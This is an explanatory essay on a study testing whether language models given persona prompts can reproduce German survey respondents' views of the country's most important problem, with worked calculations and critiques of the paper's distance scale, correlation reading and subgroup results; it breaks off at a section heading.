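# Barbara Plank and coauthors on whether language models can reproduce German public opinion

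## The question, the survey data and how respondents become prompts

A synthetic respondent is a language model that answers a survey question as the person described in a persona prompt, a short instruction in which the researcher lists traits such as age, region and preferred party. Several thousand such answers make up a silicon sample and cost a small fraction of what a real survey does. Social scientists have been trying out silicon samples since about 2022, mostly on American questions. The samples are useful only if the answers resemble those of real people with the same traits.

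In December 2024, eight researchers at LMU Munich reported a test of whether language models can reproduce German public opinion. In *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024) gave three models the traits of real participants in a German election survey, had each model name the country's most important problem, and compared the results with what the participants had written. Bolei Ma and Berk Yoztyurk are joint first authors. Their coauthors include the survey methodologist Frauke Kreuter and the seventh author, Barbara Plank, who works on natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science that deals with human language). The final version appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Vienna.

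### Algorithmic fidelity

The term "algorithmic fidelity" in the title comes from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. In response to the common complaint that language models are biased, they argue that a model learns many biases, often opposed to one another, from text by many kinds of people, and that a description of a person can elicit the matching one. They aim to reproduce the spread of answers within a group and do not claim that a model can simulate a specific individual.

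Let V be an answer (in their case a vote) and B a person's background. A model trained on internet text implicitly contains a joint distribution, P(V, B) = P(V | B) · P(B). P(B) is wrong for most purposes, because the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country. In silicon sampling, the researcher instead takes the backgrounds from a real survey and uses the model only for P(V | B), the distribution of answers given a background. This correction works if the model's P(V | B) is accurate, so a test of algorithmic fidelity has to establish that it is.

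Argyle and colleagues set four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the person's traits from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt, and the links between traits, ideas and behaviour should match those in human data. This last criterion, which they call pattern correspondence, matters most for the German study. They deliberately set no numerical threshold for any of the four.

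Their own evidence was encouraging. They built backstories for the model GPT-3 from participants in several American surveys, including the 2012, 2016 and 2020 rounds of the American National Election Studies. In one experiment, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists people had written. These tests all concerned US politics. Research on the concept has continued since GPT-3. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applies it to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and still finds meaningful differences from human samples, while *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results.

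### Why Germany

The United States is a fairly kind setting for this method. Models have seen an enormous amount of English text about American politics, and with two dominant parties a single word in the prompt says a great deal about a person. In Germany the word has to separate at least six camps, in another language. From left to right, roughly, they are:

- **Die Linke (the Left):** a socialist party with its traditional base in the former East Germany.
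- **Die Grünen (the Greens):** an environmentalist party of the centre-left.
- **SPD:** the Social Democrats, the old labour party of the centre-left.
- **FDP:** the Free Democrats, economic liberals who favour business and low taxes.
- **CDU/CSU:** the centre-right Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, in government under Angela Merkel for nearly all of the period studied.
- **AfD:** Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party that campaigns against immigration.

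The survey data also include supporters of minor parties and people who lean towards no party, and a model has much less information about both groups.

In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, Leah von der Heyde, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Alexander Wenz had already pointed out that the American successes might not carry over elsewhere, since the relationship between a population and a model's training data differs from place to place. They had GPT-3.5 predict how Germans voted in 2017. Ma and colleagues, who include Haensch, describe the predictions as inaccurate and biased towards the Greens and the Left. Because voters choose from a short list, the study left open how well a model would do when people can answer anything they like.

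### The human answers

The human answers in the comparison come from the German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES), the country's main academic election survey. Its panel members are questioned repeatedly, in rounds called waves. Ma and colleagues use waves 12 to 21, which ran from November 2019 to December 2021, a period that includes the arrival of COVID-19.

Weiß, Marquardt and colleagues (2023) give the question's exact wording in *Das Codierschema des "wichtigsten politischen Problems in Deutschland"*. In translation, it reads, "What, in your opinion, is currently the most important political problem in Germany?" The questionnaire then asks for only one problem. Respondents type whatever they want, and their answers range from a single word to several hundred. Most are very short, with an average of 2.29 words in the November 2019 wave.

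Researchers have to sort free-text answers into categories before they can count them. The survey's older codebook had over 300 codes, many of which rarely applied, and Weiß and colleagues cut it to 56. They then trained BERT, a small, older type of language model that is good at sorting text, on 32,000 answers that people had coded by hand. When tested on another 8,000 hand-coded answers, BERT assigned exactly the right set of codes 93% of the time. Weiß and Marquardt, in *Using the Large Language Model BERT to categorize open-ended responses*, describe its use on nearly 400,000 answers from 2018 to 2022.

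The survey panel used as the benchmark may differ somewhat from German voters at large, so even a model that matched the panel perfectly might not match those voters. According to GESIS, the social science institute that helps run the survey, part of the panel (Sample A) is a non-probability sample of people who had signed up to take online surveys. The GLES data description also lists a second sample of German citizens living in the country, so the panel does not consist only of volunteers.

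### One respondent, step by step

For each participant, Ma and colleagues take six traits from the survey: age, gender, the party the person leans towards, region (East or West Germany), school degree and vocational degree. They drop anyone with a missing trait. An invented participant in the November 2019 wave illustrates the rest of the procedure. She is 58, lives in East Germany, has an intermediate school diploma and a completed apprenticeship, and leans towards the SPD. When asked for the most important problem, she types *Altersarmut* (poverty in old age).

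Her answer first gets a code. The GLES rules allow up to three codes per answer but only one per term. They use this word as an example, and it counts only as poverty, not also as pensions. Ma and colleagues then merge the detailed codes into 16 broad topics, two of which are "not specified" and "don't know". Poverty falls under social policy.

Next, her traits go into a prompt written in German. It opens with a fixed instruction to identify the most important problem facing Germany in November 2019 in one concise sentence, without using introductory phrases or repeating the information supplied. It also tells the model to answer as a respondent with German citizenship. Two sentences then give her exact age, gender, qualifications and region, and the party she mainly supports. The model receives no other information about her, so it does not have her real answer.

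The team gave the prompt to Llama-2-13b-chat from Meta, Gemma-7b-it from Google and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct from Mistral. All three models have public weights and were trained further to follow instructions. They date from 2023 and early 2024 and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their failures are limited evidence about newer systems. The 25 generation runs across all experiments took about 75 hours of GPU time at 1.16 answers a second, which comes to roughly 310,000 synthetic answers.

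Suppose a model produces this answer: "The most important problem facing Germany in November 2019 is the shortage of affordable housing, which hits people with small pensions hardest." A classifier then assigns it to topics. In the merged scheme, housing belongs to economic policy and pensions to social policy. But pensions only illustrate the main point here, and under the coding rules human coders should ignore illustrations. A strict coder would therefore record only economic policy.

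The model got this woman's answer wrong, but that matters little for the main comparison. Ma and colleagues count her real answer in the totals for all respondents and for each group she belongs to, such as SPD supporters, women and East Germans. They count the synthetic answer in the model's matching totals. Then they measure how far apart the two distributions are, mainly with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when they are identical. The model can be wrong about her and still do well if its errors cancel out across the group.

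### How good is the sorting?

To build the classifier, the team drew 500 outputs at random from each model, and two people labelled all 1,500 by hand, settling the few disagreements by discussion. The team used the labelled outputs to fine-tune a German version of BERT, which reached a weighted F1 score of 0.93 on test data. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1.

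That is a good score, but common topics dominate it because of the weighting. Media and communication, for instance, made up about 0.1% of the outputs at most, so a random draw of 1,500 would contain one or two examples, hardly enough for the classifier to learn the topic. This probably has little effect on the overall comparison, but it could matter to anyone interested in a rare concern.

A more serious worry is that the classifier was trained only on model text. The human answers seem to have been coded by the other BERT, which was trained on human text, since GESIS describes the dataset that Ma and colleagues cite for their coding scheme as coded this way. Both classifiers follow the same codebook and start from a German BERT. But if one is slightly more likely to label a vague complaint as, say, a matter of values and political culture, the result will look like a difference of opinion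 between people and models. Running a few thousand human answers through the classifier built for the models would show directly whether the topic shares change.

The texts themselves are also very unlike. These are the averages for November 2019:

| | Words per answer | Topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama 2 | 25.65 | 1.20 |
| Gemma | 36.37 | 1.03 |
| Mixtral | 43.75 | 1.33 |

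A longer answer has more room for a second topic, and the classifier did find more topics for Llama 2 and Mixtral. The researchers caused part of the gap in length, because their prompt requires a sentence and the survey does not. The prompt also leaves out the word "political" and the phrase "in your opinion", so people and models answered slightly different questions. The models did not follow some of the instructions. Gemma began 96% of its answers by repeating the person's traits, and Llama 2 began 96% of its with a stock phrase about the most important problem facing Germany. Ma and colleagues concede that a reader could pick out the synthetic answers by style alone. All three models therefore fail the first of the four criteria for algorithmic fidelity, and the study is really about whether they produce the right topics.

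### Why not use multiple choice?

A list of 16 topics labelled A to P would make a classifier unnecessary. Many earlier studies used lettered options like these. Instead of letting the model write an answer, they looked at the probability it assigned to each letter as the first token (the first word or piece of a word) of its reply, and counted the most probable letter as its choice.

However, a model trained for conversation often starts with something other than an option, such as "Sure", or declines to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the first-token choice differs from the answer the model goes on to write. Xinpeng Wang, Ma, Kreuter and Plank worked on both this paper and the German study. The team put 414 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to six models, asking each question ten times with the options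 in a different order. The first-token choice and the written answer differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in as few as 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained a good part of the mismatch, but far from all of it.

The prompt could also easily skew the first-token method's results. When the prompt contained the sample answer "Answer: C", the method recorded the largest Llama 2 model as choosing C about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread much more evenly.

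Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, then tested this on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU. The first token and the written answer disagreed 56.8% of the time for Gemma-7b and 35.3% for Llama-2-13b, two of the three models in the German study. For the third, Mixtral, Wang and colleagues had found only 9.0%. Written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options, except in models whose first token and text mostly agreed. These rates come from factual questions and need not hold for opinions. Even so, a first-token version of the German study would have been unreliable for Gemma and Llama 2.

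Free text has a further advantage here because the survey respondents had no list to choose from either. The drawback is that it requires a classifier, which adds uncertainty. On balance, free text seems the right choice, because anyone can check for the classifier's errors by reading a sample of the answers.

### Plank's interest in human variation

Most of Plank's relevant work is about annotation, the labels that people attach to text so that a machine can learn from them. Researchers usually collect several labels per item and keep the majority label. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that this discards real information. When people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, some may have made mistakes, but often more than one reading is plausible. She calls these plausible differences human label variation, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because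 the latter implies that the views cannot all be right. On this view, researchers should compare a model's output with the whole distribution of human answers, and she lists the Jensen-Shannon measure as one way to do this.

The question about Germany's most important problem is a pure case of what Plank describes, although survey respondents are not annotators. The question has no correct answer that a majority vote could recover, so a model can only aim to reproduce the distribution of answers.

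Plank made the connection to surveys in October 2024, two months before the German study appeared, in a keynote to survey researchers at the University of Maryland. Her slides, *Bridging NLP & Survey Research* (Plank, 2024), are mostly cautionary. She warned about the first-token problem and models' tendency to choose option A, and said that models were not yet ready to replace human judges in evaluating text. Her open questions included how human label variation bears on values, opinions and attitudes in language models.

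Plank sets out more of an agenda in her later texts. In *Human-centered LLMs for Inclusive Language Technology* (2025), she argues that systems trained on standard language and majority labels serve a narrow population well and leave out speakers of dialects and minority languages, as well as people with diverging views. She supports pluralistic alignment, the idea that an AI system should represent a range of human perspectives instead of optimising for a single one.

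Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that human variation deserves preserving for its own sake, whether or not it makes models more accurate. (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself".) They focus on the preference data used to train chatbots, in which people judge which answer is better. Collecting such data, they say, is like conducting a survey, so developers should define the target population, recruit by quota and record who the annotators are, as survey researchers do. The German study does not depend on their moral claim about preserving variation, since someone who cares only about cheap and accurate polling would want the same measurements. But Xu and colleagues also propose a measure for future work, "pluralism fidelity", which is how closely a model's distribution of answers matches the human one in a given context. The German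 study had already set out to measure very nearly the same thing.

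## How closely the models match the population as a whole

Ma and colleagues supplement the Jensen-Shannon distance with entropy, which measures how spread out a set of answers is. The distance matters more, because two sets of answers can be equally spread out but about different things.

### The two measures

Let p(x) be the share of answers on topic x. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p(x) · log p(x)

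Entropy is measured in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. It is 0 if everyone names the same topic and 4 if the answers are spread evenly over 16 topics.

To get the distance between the survey's shares P and the model's shares Q, first average the two, topic by topic, into a mixture M. Then calculate

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ · [H(P) + H(Q)]

and take the square root. The more P and Q differ, the more spread out the mixture is compared with the two originals, and the larger the distance.

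Wave 13, from April and May 2020, makes a convenient example because one topic dominated it. Reducing the answers to health policy and everything else gives:

| | Health policy | Everything else | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.974 |
| Llama 2 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.388 |
| Mixture | 75.95% | 24.05% | 0.796 |

The average of the first two entropies is 0.681. Subtracting it from 0.796 leaves 0.115, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.34. With natural logarithms, every entropy is multiplied by 0.693, and the distance is about 0.28.

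Ma and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 1, which is correct for base-2 logarithms, but their published distances don't fit that base. For wave 13 they report 0.29 across all topics. Merging topics can't create differences, so the distance across all topics must be at least as large as the distance after merging them into two groups. In base 2 it would therefore have to be at least 0.34 (0.32 without the survey answers coded "not specified" or "don't know"). Recalculating the distance without those answers, from the published shares of all the other topics, gives 0.29 with natural logarithms and 0.35 with base 2.

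So the distances almost certainly use natural logarithms, which makes their maximum √(ln 2), or 0.833, instead of 1. Gemma's published distance for respondents who were still at school equals this maximum, which means that its answers for them had no topic in common with theirs. The use of natural logarithms may come from a software default. The function for this distance in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, uses them unless the user chooses another base.

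This doesn't affect comparisons within the study, since every distance is on the same scale. But the distances have to be multiplied by 1.2 before they can be compared with those from a study that used base 2. A distance of 0.28 then becomes 0.34, so without the conversion the models' match would look too close.

### Three models in November 2019

All three models answered for the participants of wave 12, who filled in the survey between 5 and 19 November 2019. Llama 2's answers were at a distance of 0.28 from the survey results, Mixtral's at 0.29 and Gemma's at 0.62. Llama 2 and Mixtral are practically tied, at 0.287 and 0.295 in a more detailed table in the paper.

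These were the main topics, as percentages of all answers:

| | Survey | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social policy | 24.8 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
| Migration and integration | 24.1 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 7.2 |
| Environmental policy | 14.6 | 14.8 | 35.3 | 1.2 |
| Economic policy | 9.0 | 20.2 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| Security | 7.9 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Political system and processes | 7.5 | 15.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
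| Values, political culture, social criticism | 3.8 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Foreign policy | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 28.8 |
| Health policy | 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 41.6 |

For the models' topic shares to match the population's, about 35% of Llama 2's answers would have to move to a different topic, compared with 36% of Mixtral's and 75% of Gemma's. These percentages are calculated from the published shares.

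Gemma's result is explained by its mentions of COVID-19, which appeared in 42% of its answers although the prompt gave the date as November 2019. The WHO (2020) picked up the first report of the outbreak on 31 December, six weeks after the survey wave closed. Gemma's training data covered the pandemic, and the model apparently used that information despite the date in the prompt. The large share for foreign policy may be another anachronism, since that category includes the war in Ukraine, but Ma and colleagues don't break it down. They left Gemma out of the rest of the analysis. Llama 2 also mentioned COVID-19 in 3% of its answers and Mixtral in 0.2%.

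The more interesting error concerns migration, which almost a quarter of respondents named. Llama 2 mentioned it about a third as often. All three models also underrepresented social policy and security and overrepresented values and political culture. Separate classifiers could explain part of that overrepresentation, but a classifier seems less likely to have missed so many mentions of migration.

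The persona prompt does not seem to fully explain these errors. When Ma and colleagues asked Llama 2, with no persona, to estimate how Germans would have answered in November 2019, its estimates were 25–30% for climate and environment, 20–25% for the economy and jobs, and only 15% for immigration. On migration and the economy, these estimates are wrong in much the same direction as its answers with personas.

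Comparing entropy alone would not have revealed these differences. The survey's answers had an entropy of 2.93 bits and Llama 2's had 2.90, so the two were about equally varied overall, but Llama 2's answers were spread over the wrong topics. Mixtral's answers (2.56) and Gemma's (2.26) were less varied.

### Ten waves with Llama 2

Ma and colleagues then ran Llama 2 on all ten waves. The prompts differed between waves only in the participants' traits and the date, so the model had to infer from the month and year what worried Germans at the time.

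| Start of wave | Health policy, survey (%) | Health policy, Llama 2 (%) | Distance, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| April 2020 | 59.5 | 92.4 | 0.29 |
| November 2020 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 0.24 |
| February 2021 | 54.2 | 78.5 | 0.22 |
| May 2021 | 47.4 | 55.6 | 0.20 |
| Early July 2021 | 33.7 | 50.6 | 0.23 |
| August 2021 | 33.5 | 48.3 | 0.23 |
| Mid-September 2021 | 26.0 | 33.9 | 0.22 |
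| Late September 2021 | 20.2 | 34.0 | 0.24 |
| December 2021 | 57.9 | 32.0 | 0.30 |

(The November 2019 shares differ slightly from those above because the team generated the answers afresh and here counted "not specified" and "don't know" among the survey answers.)

Llama 2's answers changed with the date. They shifted to health policy in spring 2020 and gradually away from it in 2021, as the respondents' answers did. But the model overstated the share naming health policy in every wave up to the autumn of 2021, most of all in April 2020, when 40% of respondents still named something else. By December 2021, the share of respondents naming health policy had nearly tripled within about two months, while the model's share had fallen slightly. That month, 26.3% of the model's answers fell under social policy, compared with 8.0% in the survey.

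Llama 2 matched respondents much more closely on environmental policy. The share of respondents naming it rose from 2.0% in spring 2020 to about 21% around the federal election of September 2021, while its share of Llama 2's answers rose from 0.5% to about 23%. Migration never exceeded 2.4% of Llama 2's answers after 2019, although between 6.4% and 11.7% of respondents named it.

Llama 2's pretraining data ran to September 2022, nine months after the last of the ten waves, according to Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b*, a page that reproduces details from the model card. Gemma and Mixtral are newer still, so none of these results are forecasts. The training text could have contained a lot of news about the pandemic and even reports of polls on the same question. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper introducing the model, mentions a "temporal organization of knowledge" among its observations, and such an ability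 would explain why a date in the prompt has so much effect. The December 2021 result shows that having data from after an event isn't always enough to match public opinion.

An average distance of 0.24 is fairly poor compared with reusing the previous survey. In seven of the nine waves after the first, the previous survey was within about 0.12 of the new one (calculated from the published shares), while Llama 2 was at least 0.20 away. In December 2021 the two did about equally badly (0.29 for the old survey, 0.30 for Llama 2). Llama 2 was clearly better only in April 2020, when the pandemic had made the November survey obsolete and the distance between the two surveys was 0.52.

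The comparison favours the old survey somewhat, because a panel questions many of the same people again. Still, it is relevant to Ma and colleagues' suggestion that developers could keep updating a model as surveys become rarer because of their cost. The model would then be most useful after a sudden change in opinion. Llama 2 reproduced one of the two sudden changes in this period reasonably well but failed to reproduce the other, even though its training data included text from after both.

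### Is the match worse when opinion is more diverse?

Ma and colleagues report a correlation of −0.35 between the survey's entropy and the Jensen-Shannon distance across the ten waves. They conclude that the model represents the population less well as opinions become more diverse.

This looks like a mistake. A larger distance means a worse match, so a negative correlation means that the match tended to be better in waves with more diverse opinions. The correlation calculated from the published figures for the ten waves, which Ma and colleagues round to two decimals, is about −0.32, so the error seems to be in the interpretation rather than the sign. The version of the paper marked for the 2025 conference still has the original interpretation, and the conference's record of it lists no correction.

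I wouldn't replace the paper's conclusion with its opposite, because ten waves are far too few to settle whether diversity makes a population harder to match. Under the usual assumptions, a correlation of −0.35 from ten observations is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.4. The correlation also depends heavily on two waves, April 2020 and December 2021. In both, health policy displaced other topics, which lowered the survey's entropy, and Llama 2 got the size of the health share badly wrong. Removing December 2021 shrinks the correlation to about −0.15, and removing both waves changes it to about 0.4. The paper's separate claim about diversity within groups rests on a different comparison.

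### Matching a population without matching its members

The results so far concern totals. Ma and colleagues also checked how often Llama 2 gave the same topic as the individual whose traits were in the prompt. The raw agreement rate ranged from 14% in November 2019 to 56% in April 2020.

The 56% is less impressive than it sounds. If 92.4% of one set of answers and 59.5% of another are about health policy, then pairing them up at random already produces a match about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

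κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For April 2020 the calculation is roughly (0.56 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554), or 0.01. Across the ten waves, Llama 2's kappa was between 0.01 and 0.04, so its answers for individual people matched their actual answers barely better than chance.

A low kappa is compatible with a decent match for the population. If someone randomly shuffled the real survey answers among the participants, the topic shares would be exactly right and the Jensen-Shannon distance would be 0, but kappa would also be about 0. Silicon sampling doesn't aim to simulate individuals, so a low kappa isn't a failure by the method's own standard.

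Ma and colleagues also drew a stratified resample from the survey and compared it with the original answers, which gave a kappa between 0.21 and 0.29. This seems to show that much better agreement is possible from the same six traits, which would make the models' results more worrying, but I'm not sure the resample is a fair target. The traits are only weakly linked to the answers. Even party, the strongest of the six, had a Cramér's V of just 0.16 in November 2019, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). A model that reproduced every group's distribution perfectly would probably still have a low kappa. Ma and colleagues also don't explain how narrow the strata were. If they were narrow, the resample may have paired some participants with their own answers, which would raise its kappa.

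A test with one question can't measure whether a model reproduces the links between people's opinions. A person who names migration as the country's main problem probably also has characteristic views on policing or the European Union. A silicon sample could have the correct shares on each of these questions and still combine the answers in ways that few real people do.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, argue for this reason that researchers should compare the correlations between answers as well as the shares for each question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports evidence of this problem in four newer models, among them Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which answered questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of values and beliefs. Even where the models' answers matched the human answers closely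 on average, the correlations among the models' answers differed from those in the human data. Researchers who want to use synthetic respondents to study how attitudes are related, and not only how common each one is, would therefore need a stricter test than topic shares.

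## Which parties and social groups are represented badly

A model can get topic shares roughly right for a whole sample but wrong for most of the groups within it, so Ma and colleagues repeated their comparison for each group. Llama 2 did best with supporters of the Greens and the Left, which the researchers took as a sign that the model favours left-leaning parties. Their results for Mixtral don't fit that interpretation well, and other German studies only partly support it.

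### Does agreement within a group help?

Subgroup entropy is the entropy of the answers within one group. For the supporters of party g it is

H(g) = −Σ p(x | g) · log p(x | g)

where p(x | g) is the share of them who name topic x. Information gain compares this with the entropy H of everyone's answers. Averaged over all parties and weighted by their size, it is

I = H − Σ p(g) · H(g)

and it measures how much knowing a person's party narrows down the likely answer. Ma and colleagues also look at the difference H − H(g) for each party separately. The weighted average can't be negative, but the figure for a single party can, if its supporters disagree with one another more than the population does.

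If half of a party's supporters name the environment and the other half split evenly among migration, health, the economy and social policy, their subgroup entropy is 2 bits. The survey's overall entropy in November 2019 was 2.93 bits, so the gain for this party would be 0.93 bits.

Over the ten waves, Llama 2 tended to match a party's supporters better when they agreed more among themselves. That is plausible, since a model that correctly predicts a united group's favourite topic already has most of the distribution right. If a model instead swapped the shares for environment and migration in the example above, the entropy would stay the same, but the distance would be 0.35 on the paper's scale. In November 2019, Llama 2 had a larger distance than that for only one party group.

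The evidence for this trend is also weak, since three of the eight party groups, which include minor parties and "no party", depart from it. Llama 2 matched supporters of the Left and the Greens better than their subgroup entropy would predict, and AfD supporters worse. The abstract says that the model matches AfD supporters least of all, but that isn't true of every wave.

### The parties in November 2019

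These are the distances between each group's real and synthetic answers in the wave before the pandemic, ordered by Llama 2's results:

| Party the person leans towards | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 0.232 | 0.556 | 0.639 |
| Left | 0.256 | 0.267 | 0.594 |
| SPD | 0.275 | 0.318 | 0.619 |
| Minor party | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.606 |
| CDU/CSU | 0.325 | 0.301 | 0.612 |
| AfD | 0.329 | 0.351 | 0.618 |
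| No party | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.651 |
| FDP | 0.374 | 0.423 | 0.648 |

Llama 2's ranking of the parties, from best matched to worst, runs roughly from left to right, except that the FDP comes last. The AfD is nearly level with the CDU/CSU. Mixtral matched the Left best and the Greens worst by a wide margin, and it also matched the CDU/CSU better than the SPD. Gemma's answers mentioned COVID-19 so often that its ranking means little. The Left is matched well throughout, but only Llama 2 shows a general tilt towards left-leaning parties.

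Mixtral seems to represent Green supporters badly because it exaggerates their views. Its answers for Green and AfD supporters had much lower entropy than its answers as a whole, and Ma and colleagues warn that it may be producing stereotypes of both groups. Overall, Mixtral named environmental policy more than twice as often as respondents did, and the Green personas probably account for much of the excess.

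If 35% of Green supporters (an invented figure) named the environment and a model had all of them name it, the distance would be 0.55, almost exactly Mixtral's result. The model would get the party's favourite topic right but miss the answers of the other 65%. Llama 2 kept more of the variety within each party, and its entropies were closer to the survey's.

Ma and colleagues connect Mixtral's behaviour to earlier work by James Bisbee and coauthors, who found that GPT-3.5 could reproduce survey averages but with too little variation around them. This is a problem for pollsters because the average looks fine even though people who disagree with their own party are missing.

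### Why might AfD supporters be matched badly?

Ma and colleagues name training data and human-feedback tuning (further training on people's ratings of a model's answers) as possible reasons for Llama 2's better match with the Greens and the Left. Either could also worsen its match with the AfD.

In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, the study of GPT-3.5 and the 2017 election, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz argue that a model trained on mainstream text learns about typical, well-researched voters but has little information about AfD voters and other atypical people. They also cite an estimate that less than 5% of online content is in German, compared with over 50% in English.

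Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025) provide a partial test in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, which compares seven base models, which have only learned to continue text, with their tuned versions. They trained simple classifiers called probes on party statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice questionnaire, to locate the parts of each network associated with each party. They then fed in personas and measured how strongly those parts responded, rather than relying on the models' written answers.

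Most of the base models leaned towards the AfD, and the tuned versions shifted towards the CDU and, to a lesser extent, the parties to its left. This fits the idea that tuning works against the AfD, and is hard to reconcile with training text generally containing too little AfD material. Llama 2 was an exception. Its base version had no lean towards the AfD for tuning to remove, so its training data seem a likelier cause than tuning.

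That inference is weak, though, because Ball and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, while the German opinion study used the 13-billion version. Predicting too few AfD votes is also a different error from misjudging what AfD supporters worry about.

A third possible explanation is that Llama 2 hardly ever mentioned migration. In the 2017 survey data, people who wanted to limit immigration were more likely to vote for the AfD. AfD supporters therefore probably name migration more often than other people, though this is an inference rather than a measured result. If so, a model that rarely names migration will represent this group worst.

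The timing fits this explanation better than the other two. Llama 2's training was the same in every wave, and in November 2019 the AfD ranked in the middle of the parties. If it was last over all ten waves, it fell behind later. After November 2019, Llama 2 also mentioned migration even less often relative to the survey. The synthetic sample would then have missed AfD supporters who were still concerned about migration. Comparing the topics by party in each wave would show whether this happened.

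### Age, education and region

For the other traits, Ma and colleagues conclude in their appendix that Llama 2 favours Western, younger and more educated people. They call this a "WEIRD" bias, after a term from psychology for the habit of treating people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies as typical of humanity. These are some of the November 2019 distances:

| Group | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
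|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.233 | 0.246 |
| Aged 30–44 | 0.310 | 0.310 |
| Aged 45–59 | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| Aged 60 and over | 0.286 | 0.299 |
| West Germany | 0.285 | 0.299 |
| East Germany | 0.300 | 0.294 |
| University degree | 0.287 | 0.334 |
| No vocational training completed | 0.289 | 0.242 |
| Secondary school diploma | 0.320 | 0.241 |
| No school diploma | 0.385 | 0.348 |
| Still at school | 0.680 | 0.379 |
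| Vocational internship or volunteer work | 0.491 | 0.278 |

Both models matched the youngest adults best and the over-60s second best, so the fit doesn't simply get worse with age. According to the appendix, older people are less well represented on average over the ten waves, but according to the main text, no age group has a consistently lower distance. Both can be true if the ranking changes from wave to wave, but then the average is weak evidence of a bias.

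The evidence for Llama 2 is better on education. The model matched people with no school diploma, or with only a secondary school diploma (apparently the *Hauptschulabschluss*, the lowest regular certificate), less well than people with higher qualifications, in this wave and on average. Mixtral showed nearly the reverse. It did better with people who had only a secondary school diploma than with any other school group, and better with people without vocational training than with university graduates.

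The gap between East and West Germany was consistent across waves for Llama 2, but it was only 0.015 in November 2019, and Mixtral had a tiny gap in the other direction. "Western" also doesn't fit well as a label for this gap, because the W in WEIRD distinguishes Western societies from the rest of the world, and both halves of Germany are part of a Western society.

Llama 2 exaggerates how strongly region and gender are associated with topic. In the November 2019 survey, the association, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.06 for region and 0.08 for gender. In Llama 2's answers, it was 0.15 and 0.16. GPT-3.5 made a similar error in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*. In its predictions, living in East Germany made a vote for the Left or the AfD more likely, and being a woman made a vote for the Greens or the Left more likely, although the survey showed neither effect once the other traits were taken into account.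 For party, Llama 2's association was almost the same as the survey's, at 0.17 against 0.16. This is only modest reassurance, because Cramér's V measures how strongly party and topic are associated, not whether the right topics are matched with the right parties.

Some of the largest distances in the table probably say more about the size of the group than about the model. In a group of one, the real and synthetic answers either match or they don't, so the distance is 0 or the maximum. More generally, if two samples of n answers come from the same population and k topics are in use, chance alone produces an average divergence (the distance before taking the square root) of about

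(k − 1) / (4n)

in natural logarithms. With 14 topics and 40 people, this corresponds to a distance of about 0.28, as large as Llama 2's for the whole population. With 400 people it is about 0.09.

The published averages imply that eight or nine thousand people took part in the November 2019 comparison, so a party with 5% of them would have at least 400 supporters. With that many, chance would add only about 0.01 to a measured distance of 0.33. The gap between the Greens and the AfD in Llama 2's results is therefore probably real, while the gap of 0.004 between the AfD and the CDU/CSU means nothing. There must be very few voting-age respondents still at school, so their figure of 0.680 is unreliable. The formula also gives better scores to groups that use fewer topics, so a small part of the link between agreement and good fit may be an artefact.

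Group size doesn't explain everything, however. Both models were tested on the same people who had completed an internship or volunteer work, and Mixtral's distance for them was an unremarkable 0.278. Llama 2's 0.491 is probably a real failure, and this was also its worst vocational group on average over the ten waves. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) report something similar for the United States in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They tested two open-weight chat models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey. Persona prompts changed little for most questions, but the distortions disproportionately affected a few questions and underrepresented groups.

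### Why other German studies rank the parties differently

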